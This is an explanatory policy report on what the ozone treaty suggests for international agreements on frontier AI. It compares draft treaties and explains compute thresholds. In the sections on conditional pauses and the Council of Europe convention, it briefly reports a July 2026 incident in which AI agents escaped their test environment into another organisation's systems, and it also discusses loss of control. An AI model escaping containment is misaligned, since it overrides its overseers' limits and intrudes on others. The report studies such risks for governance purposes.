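Article 6 requires the parties to review their limits at least every four years, using reports from panels of experts. The three panels cover atmospheric science, effects on health and the environment, and technology and economics. Governments decide what to do about the panels' findings. A chronology by NOAA, the US agency for oceans and the atmosphere, lists scientific assessments in 1989, a year before the London decisions, and in 1991, a year before those in Copenhagen.

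The technology panel may be the more unusual invention. Its members include engineers from the industries concerned, who know whether a factory can do without a particular solvent and what the change would cost. This lets companies exaggerate the difficulties, but rival firms with a substitute to sell have reason to correct them. The panel also advises on exemptions, such as the one that let manufacturers keep using CFCs in asthma inhalers until alternatives were ready.

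Hundreds of scientists write and review the atmospheric assessments. The latest is NOAA's *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (2026). Its executive summary is out, and the full report is due at the end of the year.

### Trade restrictions, delays and money

Article 4 was meant to prevent countries outside the protocol from continuing to make CFCs and winning customers from countries that had stopped. Parties had to ban imports of the listed chemicals from non-parties within a year of the protocol's entry into force, and later had to ban imports of products containing them, such as refrigerators. From 1993 a party could no longer subtract exports to non-parties when it calculated its consumption. A non-party could avoid the restrictions by proving that it met the protocol's limits. The rule also gives states a reason to accept amendments, because a state that has not accepted the controls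 on a substance counts as a non-party for trade in it.

Developing countries that used less than 0.3 kilograms of the original substances per person could delay each step by ten years. In 1987 they were offered little else except promises of technical help, and China and India stayed out. The London meeting created the Multilateral Fund, through which richer parties pay "all agreed incremental costs", meaning the extra expense of changes such as converting a refrigerator factory to a different gas. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992. The timing suggests that the money mattered, but the trade restrictions were starting to apply in the same years, so their effects are hard to separate.

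The protocol acknowledges that developing countries' ability to comply will depend on the funding. A country that cannot comply because the money has not arrived may notify the secretariat, and the parties then suspend the usual procedure for breaches until they have met to discuss the case. In November 2026 the parties agreed on US$695 million in funding for 2027–2029, including $335 million left over from earlier years, according to the Ozone Secretariat.

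### The CFC-11 that nobody reported

The Secretariat says that 99.5% of ozone-depleting substances have been phased out. The ozone layer is recovering more slowly because CFCs stay in the atmosphere for decades. The World Meteorological Organization (WMO) expects ozone to return to its 1980 level around 2066 over the Antarctic, 2045 over the Arctic and 2040 elsewhere. Douglass and colleagues describe a simulation of a world without the treaty, in which CFC and halon emissions grew by 3% a year and severe ozone loss had spread across the globe by 2060. Other rules or new products might have slowed that growth, so the simulation probably overstates the treaty's effect, though even much slower growth would have done great harm.

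By 2010 all the parties were supposed to have stopped making CFC-11, which manufacturers had used to blow foam. In May 2018 scientists led by Stephen Montzka of NOAA reported, based on air samples from remote stations around the world, that somebody was probably making it again. CFC-11 lasts about 52 years on average in the atmosphere, so with no emissions its concentration would fall by nearly 2% a year. It had been falling more slowly than that because old foam and refrigerators were still leaking. Those leaks should have dwindled, but after 2012 the concentration fell only about half as fast as before. The team calculated that emissions had risen by about 13,000 tonnes a year, or about 25%. The gap in concentration between the two hemispheres had also widened, which pointed to a source in the north, and polluted air reaching Hawaii suggested eastern Asia.

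The Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, then found Chinese foam makers who admitted using CFC-11 because it was cheap. In 2019 researchers used data from monitoring stations in South Korea and Japan to trace 40–60% of the global increase to eastern China. No station was well placed to locate the source of the rest. Chinese authorities inspected foam factories and closed illegal plants, and by 2019 global CFC-11 emissions had fallen to roughly their earlier level.

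Governments' own reports had shown none of this, so the treaty depended on outside measurement to catch the cheating, and even that took about six years. Such measurement may become harder. Arete News' *Ozone recovery advances as the global monitoring network shrinks* (2026) reports a WMO warning that the ability to track long-term recovery is disappearing. At their November meeting, the parties could not agree on how to run new stations in regions with few. They also could not explain why the air contains more HFC-23, a potent greenhouse gas, than countries' reports imply, and they settled for voluntary data sharing and further study.

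Another problem is that the protocol's definition of "production" excludes chemicals that a factory uses up entirely as feedstock for other products. Negotiators excluded them because they thought very little would escape. Down To Earth's *Repair delayed* (2026) describes an April 2026 study that found this use grew by 163% between 2000 and 2024, and that about 3.6% leaks out instead of the assumed 0.5%. Even if every party obeys the rules, leaks at current rates could delay ozone recovery at middle latitudes by about seven years (range six to eleven).

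### Why the climate treaties went differently

Governments tried the same sequence for climate change. They adopted a framework convention in 1992, then the Kyoto Protocol in 1997, which set limits only for developed countries. The United States never ratified the protocol, and Canada withdrew from it. Under the 2015 Paris Agreement, each country chooses its own target and has no legal obligation to meet it. Carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels are now more than 60% higher than in 1992.

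Cost explains the difference much better than scientific doubt does. In The Conversation (2018), the NOAA scientist Sean Davis says that when governments signed the Montreal Protocol, "we were less certain then of the risks of CFCs" than scientists now are about greenhouse gases. But CFCs were a small part of the chemical industry, whereas fossil fuels still supply about four-fifths of the world's energy. In 1987 the US Environmental Protection Agency estimated that controlling CFCs would bring Americans benefits worth far more than the cost, mostly from fewer skin cancer deaths, even if no other country acted. Few governments could have made a similar estimate for giving up coal.

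The climate treaties also lack Montreal's trade restrictions and its quick route to new limits. Kyoto's second round of targets, for 2013 to 2020, was in an amendment that countries had to ratify. The amendment entered into force on 31 December 2020, the day the period ended.

### Which of Montreal's conditions hold for frontier AI

Frontier AI has few producers, as CFCs did. The Irish Times calls China the only major player in AI development outside the United States, and the supply of advanced chips is even more concentrated. Trade restrictions on chips could therefore put real pressure on a state that refused to join a treaty. But CFCs brought in only about 2% of sales at DuPont, the largest producer, while some of the leading AI companies have hardly any other business.

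The lack of substitutes is a bigger problem. In early March 1988, DuPont refused to stop making CFCs. About three weeks later, after new evidence of ozone loss over the Northern Hemisphere, it announced that it would phase them out. It also expected to sell the replacements at higher prices. Narrow AI systems could take over some of the work of frontier models, such as reading medical scans, but nobody sells a general system with the same abilities and proven alignment. If a company developed one, it might lobby for a rule requiring its rivals to match it.

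AI development is also harder to measure than CFCs. Anyone with a good instrument can sample the air for CFC-11 without a government's permission. Satellite images and electricity demand can reveal a large data centre, but not what a model inside it can do or how well aligned it is. Scientists also have no single quantity, like the thickness of the ozone layer, that they could track to see whether an AI treaty was working.

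Self-interest may also discourage cooperation on AI. The United States led the push for CFC limits, but in September 2026, after agreeing with Xi Jinping on a hotline for AI incidents, President Trump explained why he wanted no closer cooperation: "I would rather not integrate because we're leading by a lot."

An ozone adjustment takes about a year from proposal to effect, and the panels report every four years. That pace suits a gas that lasts for half a century, but AI developers release several generations of models in four years, so an AI treaty would need a much faster process. The ozone parties could also start with limits that were too loose and tighten them later, because the damage built up gradually. Parties to an AI treaty might not get that chance if humans lost control of a system.

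Singapore's foreign minister has suggested a UN framework convention on AI safeguards, as Garekar (2026) reports in *Singapore proposes a UN framework convention on AI safety*. The ozone and climate treaties both began as framework conventions, so the form alone is not enough to predict what would follow. Negotiators could copy the Montreal Protocol's adjustment rule and panels, and pay for poorer countries' participation. They would still need a safer product that companies wanted to sell and a way to detect cheating without the cheater's help, and both depend on unfinished research.

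## Proposed models for an AI treaty

Researchers have written at least two full treaty texts for frontier AI and outlined several more. They disagree mainly about what states should do while nobody can reliably measure how dangerous a new model is. Some would stop development until there is good evidence that it is safe. Others would let it continue until an audit finds a danger. The most modest proposals would only require governments to tell each other when something goes wrong.

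### A halt: the MIRI draft

The most detailed draft treaty is MIRI's, written by Scher and colleagues on the premise that nobody knows how to align a superintelligence. It would halt progress towards one worldwide, possibly for decades, but let people keep using existing models. When Scher and colleagues published the draft in conference proceedings in July 2026, they still said that the political will for it did not exist.

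Articles I to III set out the parties' basic duty and the treaty's institutions. A party may not build superintelligence or let anyone in its territory build it. It must also assist, or at least not obstruct, reasonable efforts to stop states outside the agreement. The draft defines superintelligence as an AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. No inspector could safely test for that, so under Article II anyone who breaks the training limits without authorisation is presumed to be trying to build one. In an emergency, the director of the draft's technical body can change the limits for up to thirty days without waiting for the Executive Council of the United States and China.

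Articles IV to VII deal with training and hardware. Parties would ban training above one level of compute and supervise it above a lower level. A supervised run could start only after an American and a Chinese inspector, both on site, had approved it in writing. Parties would have 120 days after the agreement takes effect to get every cluster of more than 16 H100-class chips (worth about $500,000 in 2025) into declared facilities. The owners would keep the chips and could use them to run existing models, but would have to switch them off if inspectors could not verify their use.

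Articles VIII and IX restrict research, which the authors admit is "normally a bad idea" but think is unavoidable, because the compute needed to reach a given level of ability has been falling about threefold a year. If that continued for five years, a developer training at the treaty's compute limit could build a model that would take 243 times as much compute today. Parties would therefore have to stop anyone from funding, teaching or publishing banned research, which could include work on better training methods and more efficient AI chips.

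The precedent cited for this is the US Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which makes information about atomic weapons secret by default, whoever produces it. The US Supreme Court has never ruled on whether that is compatible with free speech. It might have ruled in 1979, when the government sued to stop the magazine *The Progressive* from printing an article on how a hydrogen bomb works, but the government dropped the case. A ban on publishing machine-learning papers would raise the same question for thousands of researchers.

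Articles X to XII cover information, disputes and enforcement. Parties would protect whistleblowers and offer them asylum. A state accused of a breach would have 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to explain itself. As a last resort, other parties could use force against a project to build superintelligence. Under Article XIII, the technical body would test permitted models to see whether the limits need to change. Under Article XV, a state leaving the treaty would first have to give up or disable its large chip clusters.

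Under Article XIV, an amendment takes effect for every party as soon as the United States and China agree on it. Other members can only make recommendations. The stated reasons for this rule are that it is the quickest way to keep the agreement up to date and that requiring consensus protects the limits from short-term pressure to relax them. But the rule also lets either country block tighter limits. If algorithms keep improving despite the research ban, limits that stay fixed will become less restrictive every year.

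Scher and colleagues acknowledge that under their proposal the world would lose some of the benefits of better AI, the United States would give up its technological lead, and industry and financial markets would suffer. They also concede that inspections might leak secrets and that a government could abuse the power to centralise computing and track researchers. But they argue that the present course is worse, because a company that built an aligned superintelligence might leave between one and ten people in control of it. This is a good argument for people who expect superintelligence soon, but others would be accepting definite losses to avoid a danger that may be remote.

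It is also unclear when the halt would end. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026), a study of when such agreements should be relaxed, notes that most proposals expect restrictions to end eventually, because broad ones forgo AI's potential benefits. MIRI's suggested conditions include years of success in alignment research and a consensus that the field's methods would work on a superintelligence, but MIRI leaves the details open. Both Washington and Beijing would have to agree to lift the halt, so either could keep it in place after most scientists thought it unnecessary.

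### The compute-cap draft of 2023

*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) is a much shorter text, which later papers credit to Miotti and Akash Wasil. Like MIRI's draft, it has a ban above one level of compute and regulation above a lower one, but the two differ in several ways.

Miotti's text would prohibit using or even possessing models above the cap. OpenAI's GPT-4, released that year, was trained with more than ten times the permitted compute, so the parties would have had to switch it off. MIRI's draft allows existing models, partly because developers have already published the weights of many of them and no government could collect all the copies.

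The 2023 text also leaves much more to be settled later. Parties report their own stocks of advanced chips and promise to negotiate "in good faith" on an inspection agency. The same promise in Article VI of the NPT has produced little disarmament. The treaty enters into force once any two states ratify it, even if neither has an AI industry. It does not restrict research. As algorithms improve, the parties are supposed to lower the cap at yearly meetings in Geneva, which would make the cap steadily harder to verify.

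Miotti would require every party to rehearse an emergency, for example by showing that it could stop a training run as it crossed the cap or cut off access to a dangerous model. MIRI's articles have no similar requirement. Governments could start these rehearsals without a treaty, and they would learn whether they are able to enforce one.

### Pausing only when warning signs appear

*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) proposes a treaty that would let large training runs continue as long as the developer passed its audits. Above a compute threshold, auditors would examine the model and the developer's information security and risk management. An international network of AI safety institutes like Britain's could pause development if it found the risk unacceptable. Two of the three authors work at the Existential Risk Observatory, a Dutch non-profit.

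Part of the appeal of tying a pause to audit results is that governments can sign the same treaty without agreeing on how dangerous AI is. An official who thinks the fears are exaggerated should expect the audits to find little and the treaty to impose little burden, while one who thinks the danger is close should expect a pause before long.

MIRI objects that tests may reveal a dangerous ability too late. Scher and colleagues argue that researchers cannot reliably predict when a model will develop one. By the time a test finds it, the model exists, and governments have to control how people use it as well as how developers train its successors. Scholefield and colleagues concede that evaluations are immature. Changing the wording of a prompt can significantly change the result, and Britain's institute has said that its tests cannot yet certify a system as safe. Scholefield and colleagues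 therefore propose relying on several kinds of evidence, including security and management audits. Such audits are routine in the nuclear industry, where IAEA teams read a plant's documents and interview its staff.

A harder problem is deciding who bears the burden of proof. Luca Righetti, whom Scholefield and colleagues discuss, expects that regulators will have to show that a model is dangerous before anyone agrees to a pause. A model that answers questions about biology cannot necessarily help a novice make a weapon, so he wants tests that would show whether it can, such as a randomised trial in which non-experts attempt the work with and without the model. Miotti and Wasil instead put the burden on developers, who would have to supply "affirmative evidence of safety". If an audit is inconclusive, as many would be, training continues under Righetti's assumption but stops under Miotti and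 Wasil's rule. Given the present evidence, a treaty that put the burden on developers would come close to halting training.

The network would also depend on national officials judging their own country's companies. The most sensitive tests require a security clearance and deep access to the model, so an institute may be able to run them only on models from its own jurisdiction. Other institutes would have to accept its results. An American institute would be tempted to be lenient when deciding whether an American company should pause while its Chinese rivals carried on, and a Chinese institute would face the same temptation. China had no official national institute in early 2025, although researchers had identified five organisations that together did similar work.

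Agreeing on specific triggers in advance would reduce disputes. If this treaty had been in force in July 2026, governments would have had to decide whether the escape of OpenAI's agents made the risk "unacceptable", and they could have argued about that for months. A clause naming a specific trigger, such as an agent leaving its test environment and entering another organisation's systems, would have prevented much of that argument.

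### Certifying countries, as in civil aviation

The International Civil Aviation Organization audits how well governments supervise aviation in their territory, and leaves oversight of airlines to those governments. Its standards matter because important markets apply them. In May 2021, American regulators decided that Mexico's oversight fell short of those standards, and Mexican airlines could not add new routes to the United States until September 2023.

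*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes an International AI Organization that would certify countries, rather than companies or projects, against shared standards of oversight. Certified countries could then ban imports of goods whose supply chains include AI from uncertified countries. To keep their certificates, they would also have to restrict their own trade in AI products with those countries. *Proposing an International Governance Regime for Civilian AI*, a summary by coauthors Trager, Kreps and Harack, argues that national rules will not be enough without international coordination.

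This should intrude on companies much less than MIRI's scheme, because the international body would mainly need to assess the national regulator. It would also give governments a commercial reason to join, as Article 4 of the Montreal Protocol did.

The Montreal experience also shows that such a ban could be hard to enforce. Customs officers can find CFCs in a refrigerator, but they cannot easily identify products made with CFCs but not containing them, such as electronics cleaned with a CFC solvent. The ozone parties decided in 1993 that banning these products was not feasible. A car designed with the help of an uncertified model would be just as hard to identify. Parties to an AI treaty could limit the ban to AI services and the companies that sell them, which would be easier to enforce but would put less pressure on countries outside the treaty.

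The threat of losing market access would also put little pressure on a country whose models everyone else depends on, because few governments would cut off American AI over a failed US audit. Certification looks more useful for stopping developers from moving to a country with lax rules. It does not cover military AI, and its value would depend on the quality of the standard used. AI regulators know far less about alignment than aviation regulators know about why aircraft crash.

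### A joint laboratory

Several proposals would give the most dangerous work to one international laboratory and forbid everyone else from doing it. If no rival can overtake the laboratory, its staff can spend as long as they need on safety.

Scholefield and colleagues compare three proposals. Jason Hausenloy, Miotti and Claire Dennis proposed a Multinational AGI Consortium, or MAGIC, as the only place allowed to train AI above a set amount of compute. Tolga Bilge's draft treaty has a Joint AI Safety Laboratory, which would also study alignment, and a higher limit above which nobody could train. Duncan Cass-Beggs and colleagues would define the limits by risk. Work with risks above a "tolerable" level would go to the joint laboratory, and work with "unacceptable" risks would wait until adequate safeguards existed.

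Supporters often call the idea a "CERN for AI", after the European physics laboratory near Geneva, and in 2024 the president of the European Commission expressed support for a European project under that name. An important weakness of the comparison is that CERN's founding convention rules out military work and requires the laboratory to publish its results, while a laboratory building the world's most capable AI would have to keep its weights secret, even from the governments that paid for it. Its staff would also learn methods they could take home, so a member that withdrew would leave better prepared to build its own system.

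MIRI has a more basic objection, that an international laboratory would know no better than a company how to align a superintelligence and could lose control of one just as easily. Bilge's upper limit partly answers this objection, because it would stop even the laboratory at some point. MIRI doesn't reject the idea permanently, since its possible conditions for ending the halt include a globally monitored development project that proceeds cautiously.

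*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes combining the three institutions in its title with a US-led partnership of allied governments and companies. The partnership might end competition among its members, but China would have strong reasons to race against it.

Rival governments could more easily share research that does not make models more capable. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) suggests that they pool their research on verification technology, since all of them would benefit from common tools. It cites as precedent a 1988 experiment in which the United States and the Soviet Union tested methods of monitoring each other's nuclear explosions while still competing in weapons. Both sides need verification tools before they can trust any limit on training, though a joint laboratory to develop them would not end the AI race.

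### A framework convention, and the one that exists

Singapore has suggested a UN framework convention but has not proposed a text. Its foreign minister, Vivian Balakrishnan, asked the UN General Assembly on 26 September 2026 only to explore it among "all options". According to Garekar, he also said it was "too late to call for a halt", given the rivalry between the superpowers and the money at stake for companies. He wanted rigorous testing before deployment, clear limits on what autonomous systems may do, and possibly a new institution to set technical standards.

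Turkey's president also called for a common legal framework. That same week, more than 20 countries and the European Union signed a declaration, led by Finland and Norway, supporting binding government oversight of frontier models. A framework convention therefore has more visible government support than any other treaty model in this section, perhaps because it commits governments to the least.

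José Jaime Villalobos and Matthijs Maas, whose work Scholefield and colleagues review, see other advantages in a single convention. It can cover safety, research and the sharing of benefits, whereas separate treaties might conflict. It can also set precise duties on subjects that scientists understand and general ones on the rest. Because such a text can be too vague to have much effect, they advise negotiators to list the protocols at the start, with a timetable for each, and to settle how verification will work. Cass-Beggs and colleagues have already named nine possible protocols.

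Critics such as Emma Klein and Stewart Patrick think even this is too ambitious for the near future. They point to the "painstaking process" of negotiating and ratifying agreements, and expect non-binding declarations and shared norms to come first.

The only existing framework convention on AI comes from the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with 46 member states, which opened it for signature in September 2024. It is often called the first legally binding treaty on AI, but a year later it had none of the five ratifications it needs to take effect. The United States, Britain and the European Union were among the first to sign. China took no part in the negotiations.

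Parties to the Council of Europe convention must ensure that AI systems respect human rights, democracy and the rule of law from design to retirement. They must assess risks and give people effective ways to complain. These duties apply to public authorities and to companies acting for them. For other companies, each party may either apply the convention's rules or take different measures with the same purpose. Each party must also consider, and decide for itself, whether particular uses of AI need a moratorium or ban.

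The convention's exclusions cover much of what worries people about frontier AI. The convention does not cover national defence, and a party need not apply it to activities that protect its national security. It also excludes research and development on systems that are not yet available for use, unless testing them could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. Most frontier training is research of this kind. A lawyer might argue that the July 2026 test fell within the exception once the agents had reached another company's infrastructure, but the negotiators clearly did not have such accidents in mind.

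### Reporting accidents and announcing training runs

The most modest model would require governments to warn one another, as a treaty already does for nuclear accidents. When the Chernobyl reactor exploded in April 1986, workers at a Swedish power station detected the fallout before Moscow admitted the accident. Five months later, governments adopted a convention that obliges a party to notify any country that radiation from an accident on its territory might reach.

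Miotti's draft includes a hotline between national leaders and a duty to report dangerous capabilities and suspected breaches. AI developers would have to report the same things through a similar channel. The developers' duty matters because a government cannot report an accident that a company has hidden from it. A treaty on notification would therefore need domestic laws to support it.

MIRI's staged plan would also have governments share information before anything goes wrong. They would give advance notice of major training runs, much as the United States and the Soviet Union agreed in 1988 to give at least 24 hours' notice of long-range missile launches. Once a year, the United States and China would also exchange confidential descriptions of the purpose, abilities and hardware of their most consequential AI systems, but not their weights or algorithms.

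Even with a duty to report AI accidents, a government might keep quiet, because admitting one reveals a weakness and invites claims for damages. Radiation made it hard for the Soviet Union to hide the Chernobyl accident. The victim of a runaway AI agent would find signs of an intrusion, but might not be able to tell whether the agent had escaped from a test or been sent by a foreign spy agency. That uncertainty is also the best argument for a notification duty, since a country that has had an accident does not want its neighbour to mistake it for an attack. But even if every government reported honestly, the duty would not limit what developers could build.

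### Which models fit together

Several of the models address different problems, so a single treaty could combine them. Bilge and Cass-Beggs assign theirs to different levels of compute or risk. Companies work under regulation at the lower levels, only the joint laboratory may work above that, and nobody may exceed the top limit. MIRI's draft includes a conditional pause within its halt, because the technical body can stop a supervised training run that shows worrying abilities. Certification could be added to almost any of the other models to give outsiders a reason to join.

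The joint laboratory depends most on the rest. Without a ban on similar work elsewhere, it would simply be one more competitor.

A framework convention could cover all of this, starting with a protocol on notification and adding limits on training when governments were ready. MIRI's staged plan follows much the same order. Governments could later add a protocol on a halt, although Balakrishnan has rejected one and Singapore would presumably oppose the protocol at first.

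Governments that go step by step may stop after the easy steps, or follow them with limits as weak as those in climate agreements. Scher and colleagues warn that delay also makes a halt harder to verify, because more chips spread around the world and states may build secret data centres. To keep a halt possible, governments would have to start tracking chips during the early stages, well before they had agreed on any limit.

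| Model | What states give up | What parties must verify | Risk left open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halt (MIRI draft) | Large training runs, some research, and full control over big chip clusters | Where chips are, what they are doing, and what researchers are working on | Secret projects; misuse of existing models |
| Compute cap (2023 draft) | Training, use and possession of models above the cap | Stocks of advanced chips, at first from states' own reports | Better algorithms below the cap |
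| Conditional pause | The right to continue after a bad audit | Model behaviour, information security and risk management | Dangers that tests miss or find too late |
| Certification | Some trade with uncertified countries | The quality of each country's regulator | Military AI; standards that do not ensure safety |
| Joint laboratory | National and commercial frontier projects | That no rival project exists, and that the laboratory follows its own rules | The laboratory loses control of a system, or a member leaves with its methods |
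| Framework convention | Little until protocols follow | At first, mainly whether states report as promised | Years without any limit on development |
| Notification | Secrecy about accidents and large training runs | Whether governments report what they know | Dangerous development that everyone knows about |

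## Deciding which AI systems a treaty covers

A treaty on frontier AI needs a trigger, meaning a measurable fact that brings a system, a company or a building under one of the treaty's duties. Officials must be able to establish that fact before the system does harm, which can mean before its release, as the July 2026 incident showed. Governments that distrust each other must also get the same result when they measure it.

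Most proposals use training compute to decide which systems a treaty covers, largely because developers know in advance how much they will use. The preamble to the AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI, states that training "takes considerable planning which includes the upfront allocation of compute resources", as the law firm Pinsent Masons notes. But compute is only an indirect measure of danger. More compute fairly reliably lowers a model's prediction error, and lower error usually brings new abilities, though not always the expected ones. How much harm those abilities could do depends on who uses them and how well others can defend themselves.

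### How to count training compute

The standard estimate for a language model is

C = 6ND

where C is the training compute in FLOP, N is the number of active parameters (the weights that the model uses for each piece of text) and D is the number of tokens, the word fragments in its training data. The 6 comes from the arithmetic of training. To make a prediction, the network uses each active weight in one multiplication and one addition per token. Working out how to adjust the weights takes about four more operations.

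Training a model with 100 billion active parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes 6 × 10<sup>11</sup> × 1.5 × 10<sup>13</sup> = 9 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, just below the EU's threshold of 10<sup>25</sup>. Training it on another 1.7 trillion tokens would exceed the threshold.

Counting all of a model's weights, rather than only the active ones, can change which side of a threshold it falls on. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from December 2024, has 671 billion weights but uses only 37 billion of them for each token. It was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, so the formula gives 3.3 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, close to the figure Scher and colleagues cite. An official who counted all the weights would get 6 × 10<sup>25</sup> and wrongly put the model far above the EU's threshold.

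Drafters also have to define what counts as an operation. Miotti's 2023 draft defines FLOP as 32-bit operations, but developers now do most training with numbers of 16 bits or fewer, which is faster. A company could argue that its largest training run contained hardly any FLOP as the treaty defines them. Scher and colleagues close this loophole by counting either the actual operations or their 16-bit equivalent, whichever is higher.

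There is also no agreed standard for which computation to count, and most estimates cover only the final pre-training run, according to *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, a law journal article. The EU also counts fine-tuning (further training on a narrower set of examples) and the generation of synthetic data (training material produced by another model). Regulators largely have to trust what developers report. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) found no independent technical check on those reports in the existing rules it reviewed.

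### Where 10<sup>25</sup> and 10<sup>26</sup> came from

In October 2023 President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, which required developers to tell the US government about any model trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP and share their safety test results. No known model had reached that threshold. The order set a lower threshold of 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP for models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA. California borrowed the 10<sup>26</sup> figure for a bill that its governor vetoed in 2024. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but California used the figure again in SB 53, a transparency law that took effect in January 2026.

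In 2024, the EU adopted a threshold of 10<sup>25</sup> floating-point operations of training compute. It was meant to capture the most advanced models, which only a handful of companies made and which cost tens of millions of euros to train, according to the European Commission's *QA Commissione UE General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024). The EU presumes that a model above the threshold poses "systemic risk". The model's provider must test it, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect it from theft.

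The threshold was still 10<sup>25</sup> in the official text of July 2026, which appears in the European Commission's *Article 51*. Amendments that took effect that month postponed the duties for other kinds of AI but kept the duties tied to this threshold in place, according to Mondaq's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force*. The Commission has been able to enforce these duties with fines since August 2026.

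Officials set the higher threshold above the largest known models and the lower one near the leading models. They did not base either on an experiment showing that models become dangerous at that size, and developers have since passed both. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) forecasts that 103 to 306 models will exceed the lower threshold by the end of 2028, up from about 30 in April 2025, and that 45 to 148 will exceed the higher one, up from two.

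The EU also has a lower compute threshold, which helps companies decide whether a model counts as "general-purpose". The Commission proposed 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP in a 2025 public consultation and settled on 10<sup>23</sup> a few months later (Orrick, *EU Commission*, 2025). This tenfold change suggests that setting these thresholds involves a lot of judgement.

### The limits in the draft treaties

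The two draft treaties ban training at a level where the EU would not even presume systemic risk.

| Training compute (FLOP) | Text | What happens above the line |
|---|---|---|
| 10<sup>21</sup> | 2023 draft | Developers must show that they follow safeguards |
| 10<sup>22</sup> | MIRI draft | Inspectors must approve and may monitor the run |
| 10<sup>23</sup> | MIRI draft | Ban on further training of an existing model |
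| 10<sup>23</sup> | EU guidelines | Model that generates language, images or video normally counts as general-purpose |
| 10<sup>24</sup> | Both drafts | Ban on training |
| 10<sup>25</sup> | EU AI Act | Presumption of systemic risk |
| 10<sup>26</sup> | US order, revoked | Reports to the government |

Scher and colleagues chose a threshold of 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP partly because a training run of that size takes about a week on 16 H100 chips, so a hobbyist would not do one by accident. Models of that size have also seemed harmless so far. Their ban starts higher, slightly below the compute used for DeepSeek-V3, to leave a margin for better algorithms. The draft's technical body could still authorise larger runs for purposes such as medicine or self-driving cars.

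Miotti's lower threshold would affect many more people. A training run of 10<sup>21</sup> FLOP takes less than a day on the same 16 chips, so many university projects would need to show that they had safeguards.

Other proposals reviewed by Scholefield and colleagues set the threshold at 10<sup>23</sup> (Bilge), 10<sup>24</sup> (Trager and others) and 10<sup>25</sup> (the campaign group PauseAI). They address much the same worry, but their thresholds differ because so little is known about where danger begins. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes the trade-offs in setting a threshold. One above the current frontier lets developers build models with abilities that nobody can predict. One at the frontier may already be too high, and one below it is the most cautious but may burden harmless work.

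### How a fixed limit ages

If the compute needed for a given ability falls by a constant factor *f* each year, it falls a hundredfold in log 100 ÷ log *f* years.

| Yearly fall | Time for a hundredfold fall | FLOP needed in three years for what takes 10<sup>26</sup> now |
|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 4.2 years | 3.7 × 10<sup>24</sup> |
| 6 times | 2.6 years | 4.6 × 10<sup>23</sup> |
| 16 times | 1.7 years | 2.4 × 10<sup>22</sup> |

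If the compute needed to train a given ability falls at the slowest rate, a ban on training runs above 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP would still prevent developers from reproducing, after three years, the abilities that take 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP today. At the fastest rate, a developer could by then reproduce them with a run barely large enough for MIRI's inspectors to supervise.

The threefold estimate that Scher and colleagues use comes from a 2024 study by Anson Ho and others, who measured how well language models had predicted text since 2012. They found that the compute needed to reach a given level of accuracy halved about every eight months. Their 95% confidence interval ran from five to fourteen months, equivalent to a yearly reduction by a factor of between 1.8 and 5.3.

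Analyses in 2025 that compared newer models on shared ability tests produced higher figures, about 6 in one case and 16 in another. I would be wary of the highest, because developers rarely publish their training compute and a few wrong guesses can change the result a lot. Models that catch up with the frontier may also have learned from the outputs of leading models, so some of the gain may not come from better algorithms.

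Hans Gundlach and colleagues at MIT found in 2025 that small models had improved much more slowly than earlier work implied. That work put the gain in efficiency between 2012 and 2023 at 22,000-fold. When Gundlach's team removed individual innovations from small models and added published estimates for others, they could explain a gain of less than 100-fold. Most of the rest seemed to come from designs whose advantage grows with the size of the training run. If that is right, a low limit on the size of training runs would stay effective for longer than the headline figures suggest, because many of the gains would appear only in runs that the treaty bans.

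Progress can also come in jumps. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the network design behind most language models, cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.2, equal to about two years of progress at the average rate. With a yearly review, the limit could be badly out of date for months after a similar discovery.

Whether a limit should rise or fall over time depends on its purpose. The Commission must update the EU's limit when necessary to "reflect the state of the art". If the aim is to single out the leading models, the limit has to rise as they grow, and some have already recommended 10<sup>26</sup>. A treaty meant to keep a dangerous ability out of reach would have to lower its limit instead. That would bring more and more people within its scope, and *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) concludes that finding hidden chips is the first part of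 enforcement to fail as the limit falls.

### Gains that a training limit can miss

Pistillo and Villalobos (2025) examine several ways to make a model more capable that existing compute thresholds may not cover. Developers can fine-tune a model, enlarge it, use it to train another, or spend more computation when running it.

Reinforcement learning makes the count of training operations ambiguous, because the developer may use only some of the model's attempts at a task to adjust its weights. For a model with N parameters, generating a token takes about 2N operations, and learning from one takes about 6N. If the model generates ten tokens for every one it learns from, the total is about 26N operations per learned token, more than four times the 6N given by the standard formula. MIRI's draft lists reinforcement learning as training, but anyone counting the operations would still need to know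 whether to include the discarded attempts.

In distillation, a developer trains a small "student" model on the outputs of a large "teacher". Suppose an 8-billion-parameter student is trained on a trillion tokens generated by a 100-billion-parameter teacher. Training the student takes 4.8 × 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP, and generating the tokens takes another 2 × 10<sup>23</sup>. The total is far below the EU's systemic-risk threshold, even if the teacher's training compute was far above it. The student will probably be weaker than its teacher, but much better than a model trained from scratch with the same compute.

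Fine-tuning raises the question of when a modified model counts as a new one. Under the EU's guidelines, a company that modifies someone else's model normally becomes its provider only if it uses more than a third of the original training compute, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. For a model trained with 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP, a third is 3.3 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, over three times the EU's threshold for systemic risk. MIRI's limit on further training is much stricter, at a thousandth of the original compute for a model of that size.

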